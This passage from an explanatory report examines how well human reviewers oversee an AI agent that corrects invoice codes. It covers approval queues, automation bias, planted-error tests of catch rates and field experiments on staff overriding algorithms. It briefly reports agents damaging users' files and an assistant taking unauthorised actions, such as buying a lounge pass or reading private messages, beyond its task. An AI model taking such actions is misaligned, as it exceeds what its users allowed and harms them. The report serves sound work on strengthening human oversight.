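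In the replay, though, the new system sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the other system. Protecting against stale approvals can therefore lengthen the review queue, and the longer wait can make more approvals stale. Cancelling approvals only when a relevant fact changes reduces this burden. In five further cases full of irrelevant events, a version that treated every change as important cancelled five approvals needlessly, while the version that tracked only relevant facts cancelled none. For the plumber's invoice, a new cost code or amount should cancel the approval, but a new telephone number shouldn't. However, the designers may leave out a fact that turns out to matter.

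Teams can avoid some waits without weakening this check. Boonstra's team removes 12-hour delays between time zones by letting reviewers approve a change on condition that it later passes automated tests. An invoice reviewer could likewise approve a correction on condition that the record hasn't changed and the month is still open.

### Signs of an overloaded queue

The team can watch for these signs in the queue's own log:

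- New proposals outnumber decisions for several days in a row. One busy day is normal.
- The oldest open proposal gets older every week. The average wait for completed reviews can hide this if reviewers choose the easy cases first.
- Approvals per reviewer rise while edits, comments and rejections don't, which may mean that people are approving in a hurry. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while commented reviews stayed at about three a month.
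- The overall wait falls but proposals that receive a careful review remain slow, because more of the work is going around the reviewers.
- The system rejects more approved corrections because the record has changed.
- The agent keeps filing errors whose earlier proposals lapsed.

The share of proposals that get reviewed is, by itself, a poor measure of how carefully people review them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Among pull requests with no detectable AI use, the share that received a human review stayed at about 80%, but the number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell. Reviewers may have been looking less closely, but the number would also fall if the code got longer without giving them more to comment on. An invoice team can measure this more easily by comparing the time reviewers spend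 on similar proposals on quiet and busy days.

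## How often reviewers catch a wrong proposal

The invoice example assumes that reviewers catch 60% of wrong proposals, but the queue is worth more than direct writing only when they catch more than about 74%. Each ten-point increase in the catch rate adds 30 cents per proposal to the queue's value, which ranges from $2.37 if reviewers catch nothing to $5.37 if they catch everything. The team therefore needs to know how often its own reviewers catch wrong proposals.

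### Why a reviewer may approve a wrong proposal

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its strength and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An ordinary queue encourages it in several ways.

In the earlier example, a clerk has correctly coded the plumber's water cooler as office equipment, and the agent proposes changing the code to building repairs. The reviewer sees a code already filled in, so they look for something wrong with it instead of choosing a code themselves, and they approve it if they find nothing. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, an opinion piece, describes the same effect in an imagined system for student enquiries. The system picks a category, a priority and a draft reply before a member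 of staff sees the case.

The agent also chooses which evidence to cite. Its explanation cites the plumber's earlier invoices, which really were for repairs, but the words "water cooler" appear only on a bill that the reviewer has to open. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, users had approved a prompt that didn't make clear how their files would be affected.

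Approving takes one click, while checking means opening the bill and comparing it with the list of codes. Rejecting takes even more effort if it requires a written reason. Some people stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Finally, it is hard for reviewers to stay alert when most proposals are right. A reviewer who handles 140 proposals a day from an agent that is 95% accurate will see about seven wrong ones. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI coding agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in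 the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during those months, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

### What people caught in a clerical task

The task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) resembles invoice checking. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, with errors modelled on those that language models make, but presented them as extracted by an AI. Each worker saw ten tables and marked each suggested figure as correct or incorrect. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

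Workers caught 82% of figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke a rule about what counted as valid, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

With the other values in the invoice example unchanged, the queue would be worth $4.83 per proposal at the 82% catch rate, $4.68 at 77% and $3.30 at 31%. Direct writing is worth $4.60, slightly less than the queue at the two higher rates and much more at the lowest. The water cooler mistake is a rule error, because both cost codes are valid and the reviewer has to know what each one covers. Software can catch some simpler errors, such as a code that doesn't exist, before a person looks, so the errors left for reviewers may be the ones they are worst at finding.

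Accounts-payable staff know their cost codes better than online workers know emissions rules, so they may well do better than 31%. But more than half of the seven suggestions were wrong and the task was short, so a reviewer who sees one wrong proposal in twenty, all day, may do worse. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate automation bias from the difficulty of the task.

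Results varied just as widely in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a much smaller study of people working with agents that operate a computer. Excluding attempts that timed out or failed technically, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at one task, 5 of 10 at another and 10 of 12 at the hardest. A single catch rate for all work would hide these differences.

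### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments often allow an algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that set this condition and argued that people have not shown they can provide the oversight these policies depend on.

Twenty of the documents restrict fully automated decisions. Green objects that an agency can satisfy such a rule by having a person approve everything. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, but he cites evidence that people are poor at judging which outputs are wrong. London police, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also argues that people usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms. The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" oversight,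 broadly meaning that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the evidence. But he cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which training reduced automation bias without removing it.

His more basic objection is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which can be harder than making the original prediction. He concludes that the requirement gives false reassurance, leading agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise distrust, and that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the decision instead of the managers who chose the system.

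Much of this evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge can't check when making the decision. An invoice reviewer can check a proposal against the bill. The kind of reviewer may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Thirteen studies that differ in many ways aren't enough to establish that the kind of reviewer matters, but they are a reason not to apply the worst results directly to an accounts department.

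The 77% and 82% in the emissions experiment are also evidence against a blanket claim that people can't oversee a machine. The 31% supports Green's view where a decision depends on interpreting a rule. His demand that agencies show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it holds in either case, and a finance team can do the same with its queue.

### Changing the screen, the workload and the authority

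An obvious objection to Green is that reviewers do poorly because of the conditions they work under. They might catch more wrong proposals if rejecting were easier, if fewer proposals reached them, or if they had more say over what the agent may do. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, and researchers have tested versions of all three changes.

Beck and colleagues varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of their workers had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and the others only had to mark it. Workers who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also turned down fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The result supports letting invoice reviewers reject a proposal without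 supplying the right code, but only where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct proposal. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another fix the rejected ones.

In the same experiment, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Neither did making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong, so a short run of good suggestions did not make people careless. This doesn't contradict the drift among code reviewers, which developed over months.

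Workers' attitudes mattered more. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. If a manager has the agent's keenest supporters review the queue, they may therefore miss more errors.

An August 2026 experiment changed both workload and authority. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including handling email and arranging an airport trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. The main sample had 113 participants, each working under one of three arrangements.

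| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Approval rate when asked about such actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Participants who answered only the prompts a model referred to them blocked no more unauthorised actions than those who answered all 18 prompts. The model had removed eight of the eleven legitimate actions and referred all seven unauthorised ones, so seven of the ten remaining prompts deserved a refusal.

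Giving people more authority by letting them write their own rules didn't help either. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the agent was waiting for approval instead of deciding in advance. Of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writing group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. The approval rates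 in the last column are a weaker comparison because rule-writers saw only the actions they had asked to see.

These results don't translate directly into a catch rate for invoices, because an action can go beyond the task and still be welcome, and no participant risked real money or messages. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about a call to the airport approved it, perhaps because it seemed helpful. But when rule-writers had to decide on an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. Participants also reported feeling highly in control under every arrangement, so a survey of reviewers wouldn't have revealed the difference.

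A stronger change is to make people decide before they see the suggestion. Green cites studies in which this improved the combined results of people and algorithms. An invoice reviewer would pick a code from the bill and then compare it with the agent's, which removes the default but adds work. In the example, even perfect review would prevent only $3.00 of harm per proposal. After subtracting the cost of rejecting good corrections, the team could afford about $2.77 per review, which covers just over four minutes of work. If coding from scratch takes longer than that, the team should reserve it for expensive records or for a sample.

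### Placing known errors in the queue

The team can measure its catch rate by adding proposals that it knows are wrong. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, recommend this test for banks and other financial firms. For the invoice queue, it could work as follows:

1. Choose invoices that two people have independently confirmed are coded correctly.
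2. Write a wrong proposal for each, based on mistakes the agent has really made, with the kind of explanation it would give.
3. Mix these proposals into the normal queue at random times. Tell reviewers that tests happen, but not which proposals are tests.
4. Block the effect. If a reviewer approves a test, the system logs the approval and leaves the live record alone.
5. Divide the number that reviewers stopped by the number that they decided on.

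The software that writes to the accounts must itself block approved tests. If the team relies on someone remembering to cancel them, it will eventually damage its own records.

If reviewers stop 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to about 73%, which is almost the break-even point. If they stop 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%, and the team can be fairly confident that review loses money at the example's costs. At ten tests a day, running 200 would take 20 working days and about $400 of reviewers' time.

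The mix of errors in a test matters as much as the number. A test made mostly of mistyped codes might give a catch rate near 80%, even if reviewers miss most errors that depend on knowing what a code covers. The team should report the catch rate for each type of error, then weight the rates by how often the agent makes each type. The subject of a test proposal also shouldn't reveal whether it is wrong. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment with students who received AI writing suggestions, used four flawed suggestions and four sound ones on corresponding parts of their work, so a student couldn't find the flaws by rejecting every suggestion on one topic.

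Test conditions must also match normal work. Lijo's AI reviewer caught only a third of planted errors when it could look up just one line of a company's accounts, so a catch rate should come with a note of how much the reviewer could check. A test on a quiet day may overstate the catch rate of a team that does most of its reviewing in a rush at month end.

Planting errors can itself change how often reviewers catch them. If 10 of a day's 420 reviews are tests, the share of wrong proposals rises from 5% to about 7%, and reviewers who know about the tests may take more care. The measured catch rate would then be slightly higher than in a queue without tests, though a team that tests permanently keeps that benefit. The method also misses kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, so the team should still have someone recheck a sample of real approvals against the original bills.

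Hsu and colleagues would use such evidence to classify agents. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, an agent that officially needs approval for each important action would be classified as one that works alone and asks for help only when uncertain. Their paper is a working draft with no test results, and several of its authors work for the non-profit that sponsors the scheme. The principle is still sound, because an approval step that never stops a proposal only delays the agent's writes.

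### Why the queue's log is not enough

Most queue software reports an approval rate. Managers may take a high rate as a sign of a good agent or a low rate as a sign of careful reviewers. In each case below, reviewers approve 970 of 1,000 proposals. The values use the example's prices and include $2,000 in wages, which the company pays whether or not anyone opens the invoices.

| Case | Right proposals | What reviewers do | Wrong proposals approved | Catch rate | Value per day |
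|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful review | 970 | Reject exactly the 30 wrong ones | 0 | 100% | $5,760 |
| Good agent, no review | 970 | Reject 30 at random, unopened | About 29 | 3% | About $3,780 |
| Poor agent, no review | 800 | Reject 30 at random, unopened | 194 | 3% | A loss of about $7,430 |

A 97% approval rate is therefore possible with perfect review, with no review, and with an agent that fills the accounts with errors. Even if reviewers catch every error, the queue isn't worth its cost when the agent is this accurate. The reviewers cost $2,000 a day and the 30 errors they stop would have cost $1,800, so direct writing would earn $200 more, or $5,960 a day.

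Editing rates measure how often reviewers change a proposal, but not whether the changes are correct. In the emissions experiment, the suggested figure for one table was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers accepted it. A log would have shown a high rate of intervention on that table, even though nearly all the interventions were mistaken.

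Review time is no better as a substitute for the catch rate. Beck and colleagues found that workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. They also averaged 55 seconds whether their own answers were right or wrong. After the researchers controlled for other factors, workers who spent longer on the whole task tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was too weak to identify bad approvals. Many systems also record how long a proposal waited instead of how long someone looked at it. Among the code reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 while comments became rarer, perhaps because work was piling up.

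These measures are still useful as warnings. If half of a reviewer's approvals take two seconds, the team can tell without planting errors that the reviewer can't be opening those invoices. But a three-minute average could equally come from a reviewer who reads every bill or from one who leaves the screen open while doing something else.

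## Field experiments on staff overriding automatic decisions

Reviewers miss some wrong proposals, and they can also lose value by changing correct decisions. In the invoice example, these changes cost $228 a day. A person overrides an automated system by changing or cancelling its decision. Several retailers have measured the value of overrides by letting only some of them take effect, usually chosen at random.

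These retailers used their systems to decide what to stock or what price to charge, not to correct records. In the largest experiments, the system's decision took effect unless somebody changed it, so the results bear most directly on an agent with direct write access whose changes staff can undo.

### Two overrides per machine

*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company that manages more than 59,000 vending machines and about 4,000 products. An automated system plans how much of each product goes into a machine. The researchers assigned each worker to one of three rules. Some workers couldn't change the plan, some could change it freely, and the rest could reduce the planned quantity of at most two products per machine.

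| Rule | Effect on inventory | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Baseline | Baseline |
| Free overrides | Down 1.95% | Down 1.19% |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | Down 1.28% | No harm |

Workers who could override freely cut stock that customers would have bought. Workers under the limit achieved about two-thirds of that inventory reduction without losing sales. If they had only overridden less often, with the same mix of good and bad choices, sales should have fallen by about 0.78%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that workers under the limit chose better products to override. They checked this by estimating the effect of an override on products where the limit had changed what the worker did.

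A limit can have this effect because workers with unlimited overrides have little reason not to act on a weak hunch. When only two are available, a worker who uses one on a weak hunch may not have one left for a product they are sure about, so they have to compare the candidates and drop the weakest. This helps only if workers can tell their good reasons from their poor ones, and the gains were indeed largest among experienced workers. The gains were also larger for products on which workers had strong incentives and for products still in their growth stage.

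The study is a preprint, and its results cover inventory and sales, not profit. Whether free overrides lost the company money depends on what it earns on a sale and what it pays to hold stock. The experiment also doesn't show whether two is the best number, or what would happen with a limit on increases. In a simulation, tailoring the rule raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but no workers have tried the tailored policy.

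### A limit for the invoice team

Suppose the invoice agent writes all 1,000 corrections a day directly, and staff can revert any they think are wrong. A justified override saves $60 if it comes before the wrong code does any damage. An unjustified one restores the original error and loses the $8 benefit. If each override costs $2 in staff time, overriding is worthwhile when more than about 15% of overrides are justified. If staff picked corrections to override at random, 5% of their overrides would be justified.

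The figures below are invented to show what a limit can do.

| Rule | Wrong corrections reverted | Right corrections reverted | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, 100 overrides | 10 | 90 | A loss of $320 |
| Limit of 20, staff pick the clearest cases | 8 | 12 | A gain of $344 |
| Limit of 20, staff pick at random from the same 100 | 2 | 18 | A loss of $64 |

Any limit on overrides reduces the loss here because staff do less of something harmful, but it produces a gain only if they also make better choices. The vending machine sales figures suggest that the workers there did choose better.

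The same limit would be a mistake in the recommendation queue described earlier. Reviewers there reject 58 or 59 proposals a day, and 30 of those proposals are wrong. Once a reviewer has spent the time on a proposal, rejecting it is worthwhile if it has more than about a 12% chance of being wrong, and just over half of the rejected ones are. Limiting reviewers to 20 rejections would force them to approve proposals they had good reason to stop. A limit suits staff who override too much, so the team should check whether its staff do this before setting one.

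A team that limits overrides also needs a separate way to stop the agent. If the limit is 20 and one bad rule miscodes 300 invoices in a morning, staff shouldn't have to choose which 20 to fix.

### Car parts and private information

The clearest evidence on when people know better than an automated tool comes from a company that sells replacement car parts. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) examines what happened when the company's merchants, who choose what stores stock, overrode a data-driven tool. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes the experiment. The tool flagged poorly selling parts for removal, and merchants rejected more than half of its choices. The company followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial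 covered more than 30,000 products and lasted 12 months, which matters because inventory in this trade turns over only about once a year.

The merchants' overrides of the tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for growth-stage parts, but most parts were mature or declining, and for those the merchants did worse than the tool.

A new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from, but a merchant can find out about demand for it in other ways. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle replacements and buy the parts from manufacturers, so manufacturers see early demand that the retailer can't. Merchants told the researchers that they often discuss this demand with suppliers. This gives them what economists call private information, meaning knowledge that the system lacks. The explanation fits the results well, but it rests on interviews, and no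 one randomly varied which merchants received information from suppliers.

The nearest equivalent for the invoice team is a new supplier, because the agent has no earlier bills to go by. A clerk may also know from a phone call that the plumber's latest job was at a building still under construction, so the cost belongs to the construction project. If the bill doesn't mention the project, reading it more carefully won't help the agent.

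Managers also override when they lack such knowledge. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode a predictive model 48% of the time. They probably shouldn't have done so in about four in five of those cases, or 38% of all decisions. In about another 10% of all decisions, they missed a chance to improve on the model. Their judgment was more useful for new products and for parts with volatile demand.

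Managers' judgement was less useful when someone pressured them. The retailer supplied independent stores as well as its own, and the independent owners were wary of tying up cash in stock. Only 7% of managers' overrides for company stores were downward, compared with 37% for independent stores, where the stocking decisions were worse. The study covered one product category and didn't randomise anything, so other differences between the stores may account for part of this. Accounts teams face similar pressure. A department head who asks a clerk to move a charge off her budget gives the clerk a reason to override the agent that has nothing to do with which code is right.

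### Predicting which overrides will help

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of whether a company could tell helpful overrides from harmful ones before they take effect. The test took place at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, where an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country every week. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range, can replace it with a deeper discount, but theirs has to be the same in every country. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

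Zalando's own tools predicted the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's, and the researchers ranked overrides by the difference. In a pilot with about 32,900 products in 12 countries, they blocked, for 15 days, a random selection of overrides from the half with the worst predicted results. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour. In a larger experiment, with around 650,000 products in eight countries, the researchers blocked overrides for 13 days regardless of their predicted quality.

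| Overrides blocked | Prices | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: worst-ranked half | Up 30% | Down 60% | Up 237% |
| Larger experiment: all | Up 14% | Down 38% | Down 13%, not statistically significant |
| Larger experiment: better-ranked half | Up 14% | Down 51% | Down 32% |
| Larger experiment: worse-ranked half | Up 14% | Down 21% | Up 11%, not statistically significant |

Blocking the better half of the managers' overrides clearly cost Zalando money, so those overrides were useful. The case for blocking the worse half depends heavily on the pilot. Huelden and colleagues attribute the weak result in the larger experiment to having fewer products to compare, but the estimated effect was also far smaller. The 237% figure exaggerates the difference because some products in the pilot lost money under the managers' discounts, which made the total baseline profit small.

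The two-week experiments were also too short to measure the cost of unsold stock. Managers often discounted to clear items that weren't selling, and blocking a discount improves the margin on the current week's sales but leaves more stock in the warehouse. Three of the four authors worked at Zalando.

The researchers trace much of the harm to the single discount for all countries. The algorithm could charge different prices in different countries, but a manager who was right about one market had to apply the same discount to the rest. The researchers also suggest that some overrides did so well because managers who understood a trend could go beyond the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next.

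Zalando already had pricing managers approve the overrides, but in batches that could contain thousands of products. The managers checked only whether the overall level of discounts fitted the country's plans, not the individual prices. An invoice team that adds a supervisor to approve its clerks' overrides could easily end up with the same arrangement.

Ranking overrides with the system's own forecast may mark a good override as bad when the manager has information that the forecast lacks. The profits at Zalando show that the ranking still worked to some degree. For the invoice team, it would be safer to ask the clerk to explain a low-scoring change than to block it.

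### When store managers place the orders

Stock systems in small shops often recommend an order and leave the manager to place it, which is closer to a recommendation queue than to direct write access. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) reports an experiment with a chain that introduced such a system in some stores and left others unchanged. The service level, which measures how well stock meets demand, improved by 2.9% without extra inventory, and managers spent 36.5% less time a day on ordering. The system used only a moving average of past sales. Managers often ordered popular items early or in larger quantities, and said in interviews that they expected a rise in demand that the system had not yet detected. Li and colleagues think such a simple algorithm works because managers have this discretion.

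*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* summarises another account of a field experiment on ordering, one much less favourable to managers. Managers put off orders that the system recommended, rushed to place ones that it didn't, and inflated the quantities. They also departed from the recommendations more when the algorithm was precise than when it was imprecise, the reverse of what a shop would want. The researchers call this a compliance trap. They attribute it to managers trusting themselves when demand is steady and the task seems easy, and turning to the system when demand is hard to forecast.

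The two accounts are compatible. A manager can be right about the weekend's demand for cold drinks and still change a battery order that was already good. In *Putting a human in the loop*, a separate experiment on algorithmic recommendations, participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and their adjustments made the final decisions worse. But more people chose to use the algorithm when they could adjust it, so staff may avoid the system altogether if a company bans overrides.

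For invoices, the compliance trap would mean that clerks revert the agent's corrections for suppliers whose codes they know by heart and leave its corrections for unfamiliar suppliers in place. The team can check for this by comparing how often staff override the agent for regular and new suppliers.

### Who overrides well, and why

Some people are also much better at overriding than others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who can override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events. The study isn't a randomised experiment, and bail decisions are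 very different from bookkeeping, but the results suggest giving the power to override to people who have shown they use it well.

In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, a pharmacy chain let store managers set prices. They tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive, and sales and revenue fell, especially under less experienced managers and in stores with little competition. The managers only began changing prices after two months. A trial as short as Zalando's would have missed the effect, so an invoice team that introduces overrides shouldn't judge them on the first two weeks.

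Habit is another cause of poor overrides. Zara, the clothing retailer, gives its country managers recommended prices for clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot the system raised revenue by almost 6%, but managers often ignored it after the wider rollout. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that managers were still following an older rule of thumb based on how fast stock was selling. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers also departed from the recommendations more when they had more prices to set. Showing managers the revenue figure that the system was designed to maximise had no significant effect by itself. After Zara added a reference point that made the figure easier to interpret, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. Zara didn't randomise these changes.

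Staff sometimes override a system because it is designed around the wrong goal. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of five supermarkets, found that managers consistently changed automated order advice. The study then used the reasons for those changes to design a better system. Repeated overrides of the same kind may therefore point to a cost the designers left out.

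The strongest result in favour of discretion comes from an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, reported in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026). Analysts received lists of cases drawn up either by their managers or by an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. Suggesting a completion date for a case raised that share by about 4 points. The algorithm replaced the managers entirely, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have overridden it. But the result is a reason not to assume that the automatic decision is better, since the retail results depend on how good each company's system was.

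### How far the results apply to a queue

In most of these experiments the system acted by default, whereas a recommendation in a queue is carried out only if someone approves it. Reluctance to trust a machine has a different effect when the machine can't act alone, so the 5.77% loss at the car-parts retailer is not an estimate of what a queue would cost.

In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi gave vending-machine workers at a Japanese drinks business an algorithm's advice on which products to stock. The workers had to make any changes themselves, and on average they were reluctant to do so. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), they had an incentive to increase sales but said the extra work was their main reason for not following the advice. They became more willing when Kawaguchi built the workers' own forecasts into the algorithm.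 An invoice team could similarly record what a clerk knows, such as the plumber's construction job, where the agent can use it for the next bill.

The tasks also differ. Stocking depends on a forecast, whereas a clerk can check a cost code against the bill, so clerks may override an invoice agent more accurately than merchants overrode a stocking tool. Clerks may also have less private information to add, because more of the relevant information is written down.

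Most of the systems were forecasting or pricing algorithms, not language-model agents. *AutoVend* (2026) tests language-model agents on running a network of 20 vending machines, but only in simulation. The closest field evidence comes from customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. One group supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries, and these workers could take over a chat at any time. The other group handled every chat themselves.

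The agent shortened chats and barely changed how often customers came back with the same problem, but ratings for the chats it could handle fell substantially. Workers maintained the quality of service when software passed them a chat because the problem was beyond the agent. They were less effective and sent fewer messages when it passed them a chat because the customer was already annoyed. Early takeovers worked better, but lateness may explain only part of the difference, because annoyed customers are harder to help anyway and the experiment didn't randomise which chats workers took over. Overriding a cost code is also less useful once the monthly report has gone out.

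The invoice team can find out fairly easily whether its staff's overrides help by rechecking a random sample of them against the original bills. It doesn't have to wait a year for sales figures, as a retailer does. If 80 of 200 overrides are justified, the true share is probably between about 33% and 47%, well above the 15% that makes overriding worthwhile at the example's prices. If only 10 are justified, the staff are doing no better than chance, and the team should look at which people and which suppliers account for the unjustified overrides.

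## How direct writes go wrong and how to limit the damage

Staff can revert wrong corrections one at a time when the mistakes are scattered, like the 50 the invoice agent makes on a normal day. Four kinds of failure are harder to contain. One fault can spoil hundreds of records, later work can build on an error, the agent can change something it was never meant to touch, and a write can trigger an action that reverting the record can't undo, such as a payment.

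### One fault repeated across many records

Suppose someone adds a rule to the agent's instructions that every bill from a building trade belongs under building repairs. The rule works for leaks but not for water coolers or for work on a new building. It causes 200 more wrong corrections a day, and the team discovers the problem after three days. The 600 wrong corrections cost $60 each, including the work of reversing them, for a total of $36,000. Direct writing normally earns $4,600 a day, so the mistake wipes out about eight days of earnings. If the agent would otherwise have corrected those invoices properly, the company also loses the $4,800 those corrections would have earned.

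A single fault can cause many wrong corrections, as happened with a wage-averaging rule at Michigan's unemployment agency. A test of the agent's accuracy can't detect these common-cause errors if the team ran it before the fault appeared.

With a queue and three reviewers, the same fault costs about $6,000. The reviewers check 420 of each day's 1,000 proposals, including about 84 of the 200 bad ones. They catch 60% of those and approve the other 34 or so, which adds up to about 101 over three days. Much of this protection comes from the shortage of reviewers, because 116 bad proposals a day go unreviewed. The shortage also keeps hundreds of good corrections out of the records.

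The $6,000 figure also depends on reviewers recognising the fault, which is hard when every proposal cites the same plausible rule. If they caught only 31% of the bad proposals, the share of rule errors caught in the emissions experiment, the fault would cost about $10,400.

However, a queue can reveal the fault sooner. At a 60% catch rate, rejections would rise from about 25 a day to about 72, which a supervisor could notice on the first day. Stopping the agent then would limit the cost to about $2,000. Direct writes produce no rejections to count, and each extra day costs $12,000.

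Whether this protection pays off depends on how often such faults occur. The three-reviewer queue earns about $2,850 a day less than direct writing and saves about $30,000 per fault, so it pays off only if such a fault occurs more than about once every two working weeks. A queue with eight reviewers, who can see every proposal, earns only about $670 a day less than direct writing. It saves $21,600 per fault, so it pays off if one occurs more than about once every 32 working days. A team that is still changing its agent's rules could plausibly have faults that often. But finding the fault after one day instead of three would save $24,000 without any reviewers.

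### Errors that later work builds on

The invoice agent relies on earlier bills to code new ones, so a water cooler bill wrongly moved to building repairs becomes a precedent for the next. After several such bills, the wrong code looks like company practice. Reverting the first change doesn't fix the later ones.

AccountingBench, a test that the firm Penrose published in 2025, measured how errors build up over a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, Penrose gave AI models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared their results with a qualified accountant's. After the first month's close, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances. In later months, every model accumulated errors and behaved erratically, and overall balances ended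 up more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

An error of one percentage point a month would add up to about 12 points in a year, so the gap grew somewhat faster than simple addition would explain. That fits Penrose's description of compounding errors, although two figures aren't enough to establish how the errors grew. The models also did a much larger job than fixing cost codes. The most useful warning for the invoice team is that a company that tested the strongest models for only one month would have seen little wrong with them.

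The models in that test date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger. Digits, which sells accounting software, argues that accuracy was never the main obstacle to AI bookkeeping. It blames sending data from the ledger to an outside tool and back, which adds delay and can leave the two versions inconsistent. Digits is defending its own design, but even a very accurate agent will make mistakes if it relies on a wrong entry from last month.

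Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that DualEntry, another accounting-software vendor, tested 19 models on 101 accounting workflows, and the best was 77.3% accurate. The score suggests how often a model gets a task wrong, but because the tasks were separate, it doesn't measure how errors build up when a model spends the rest of the year working from its earlier results.

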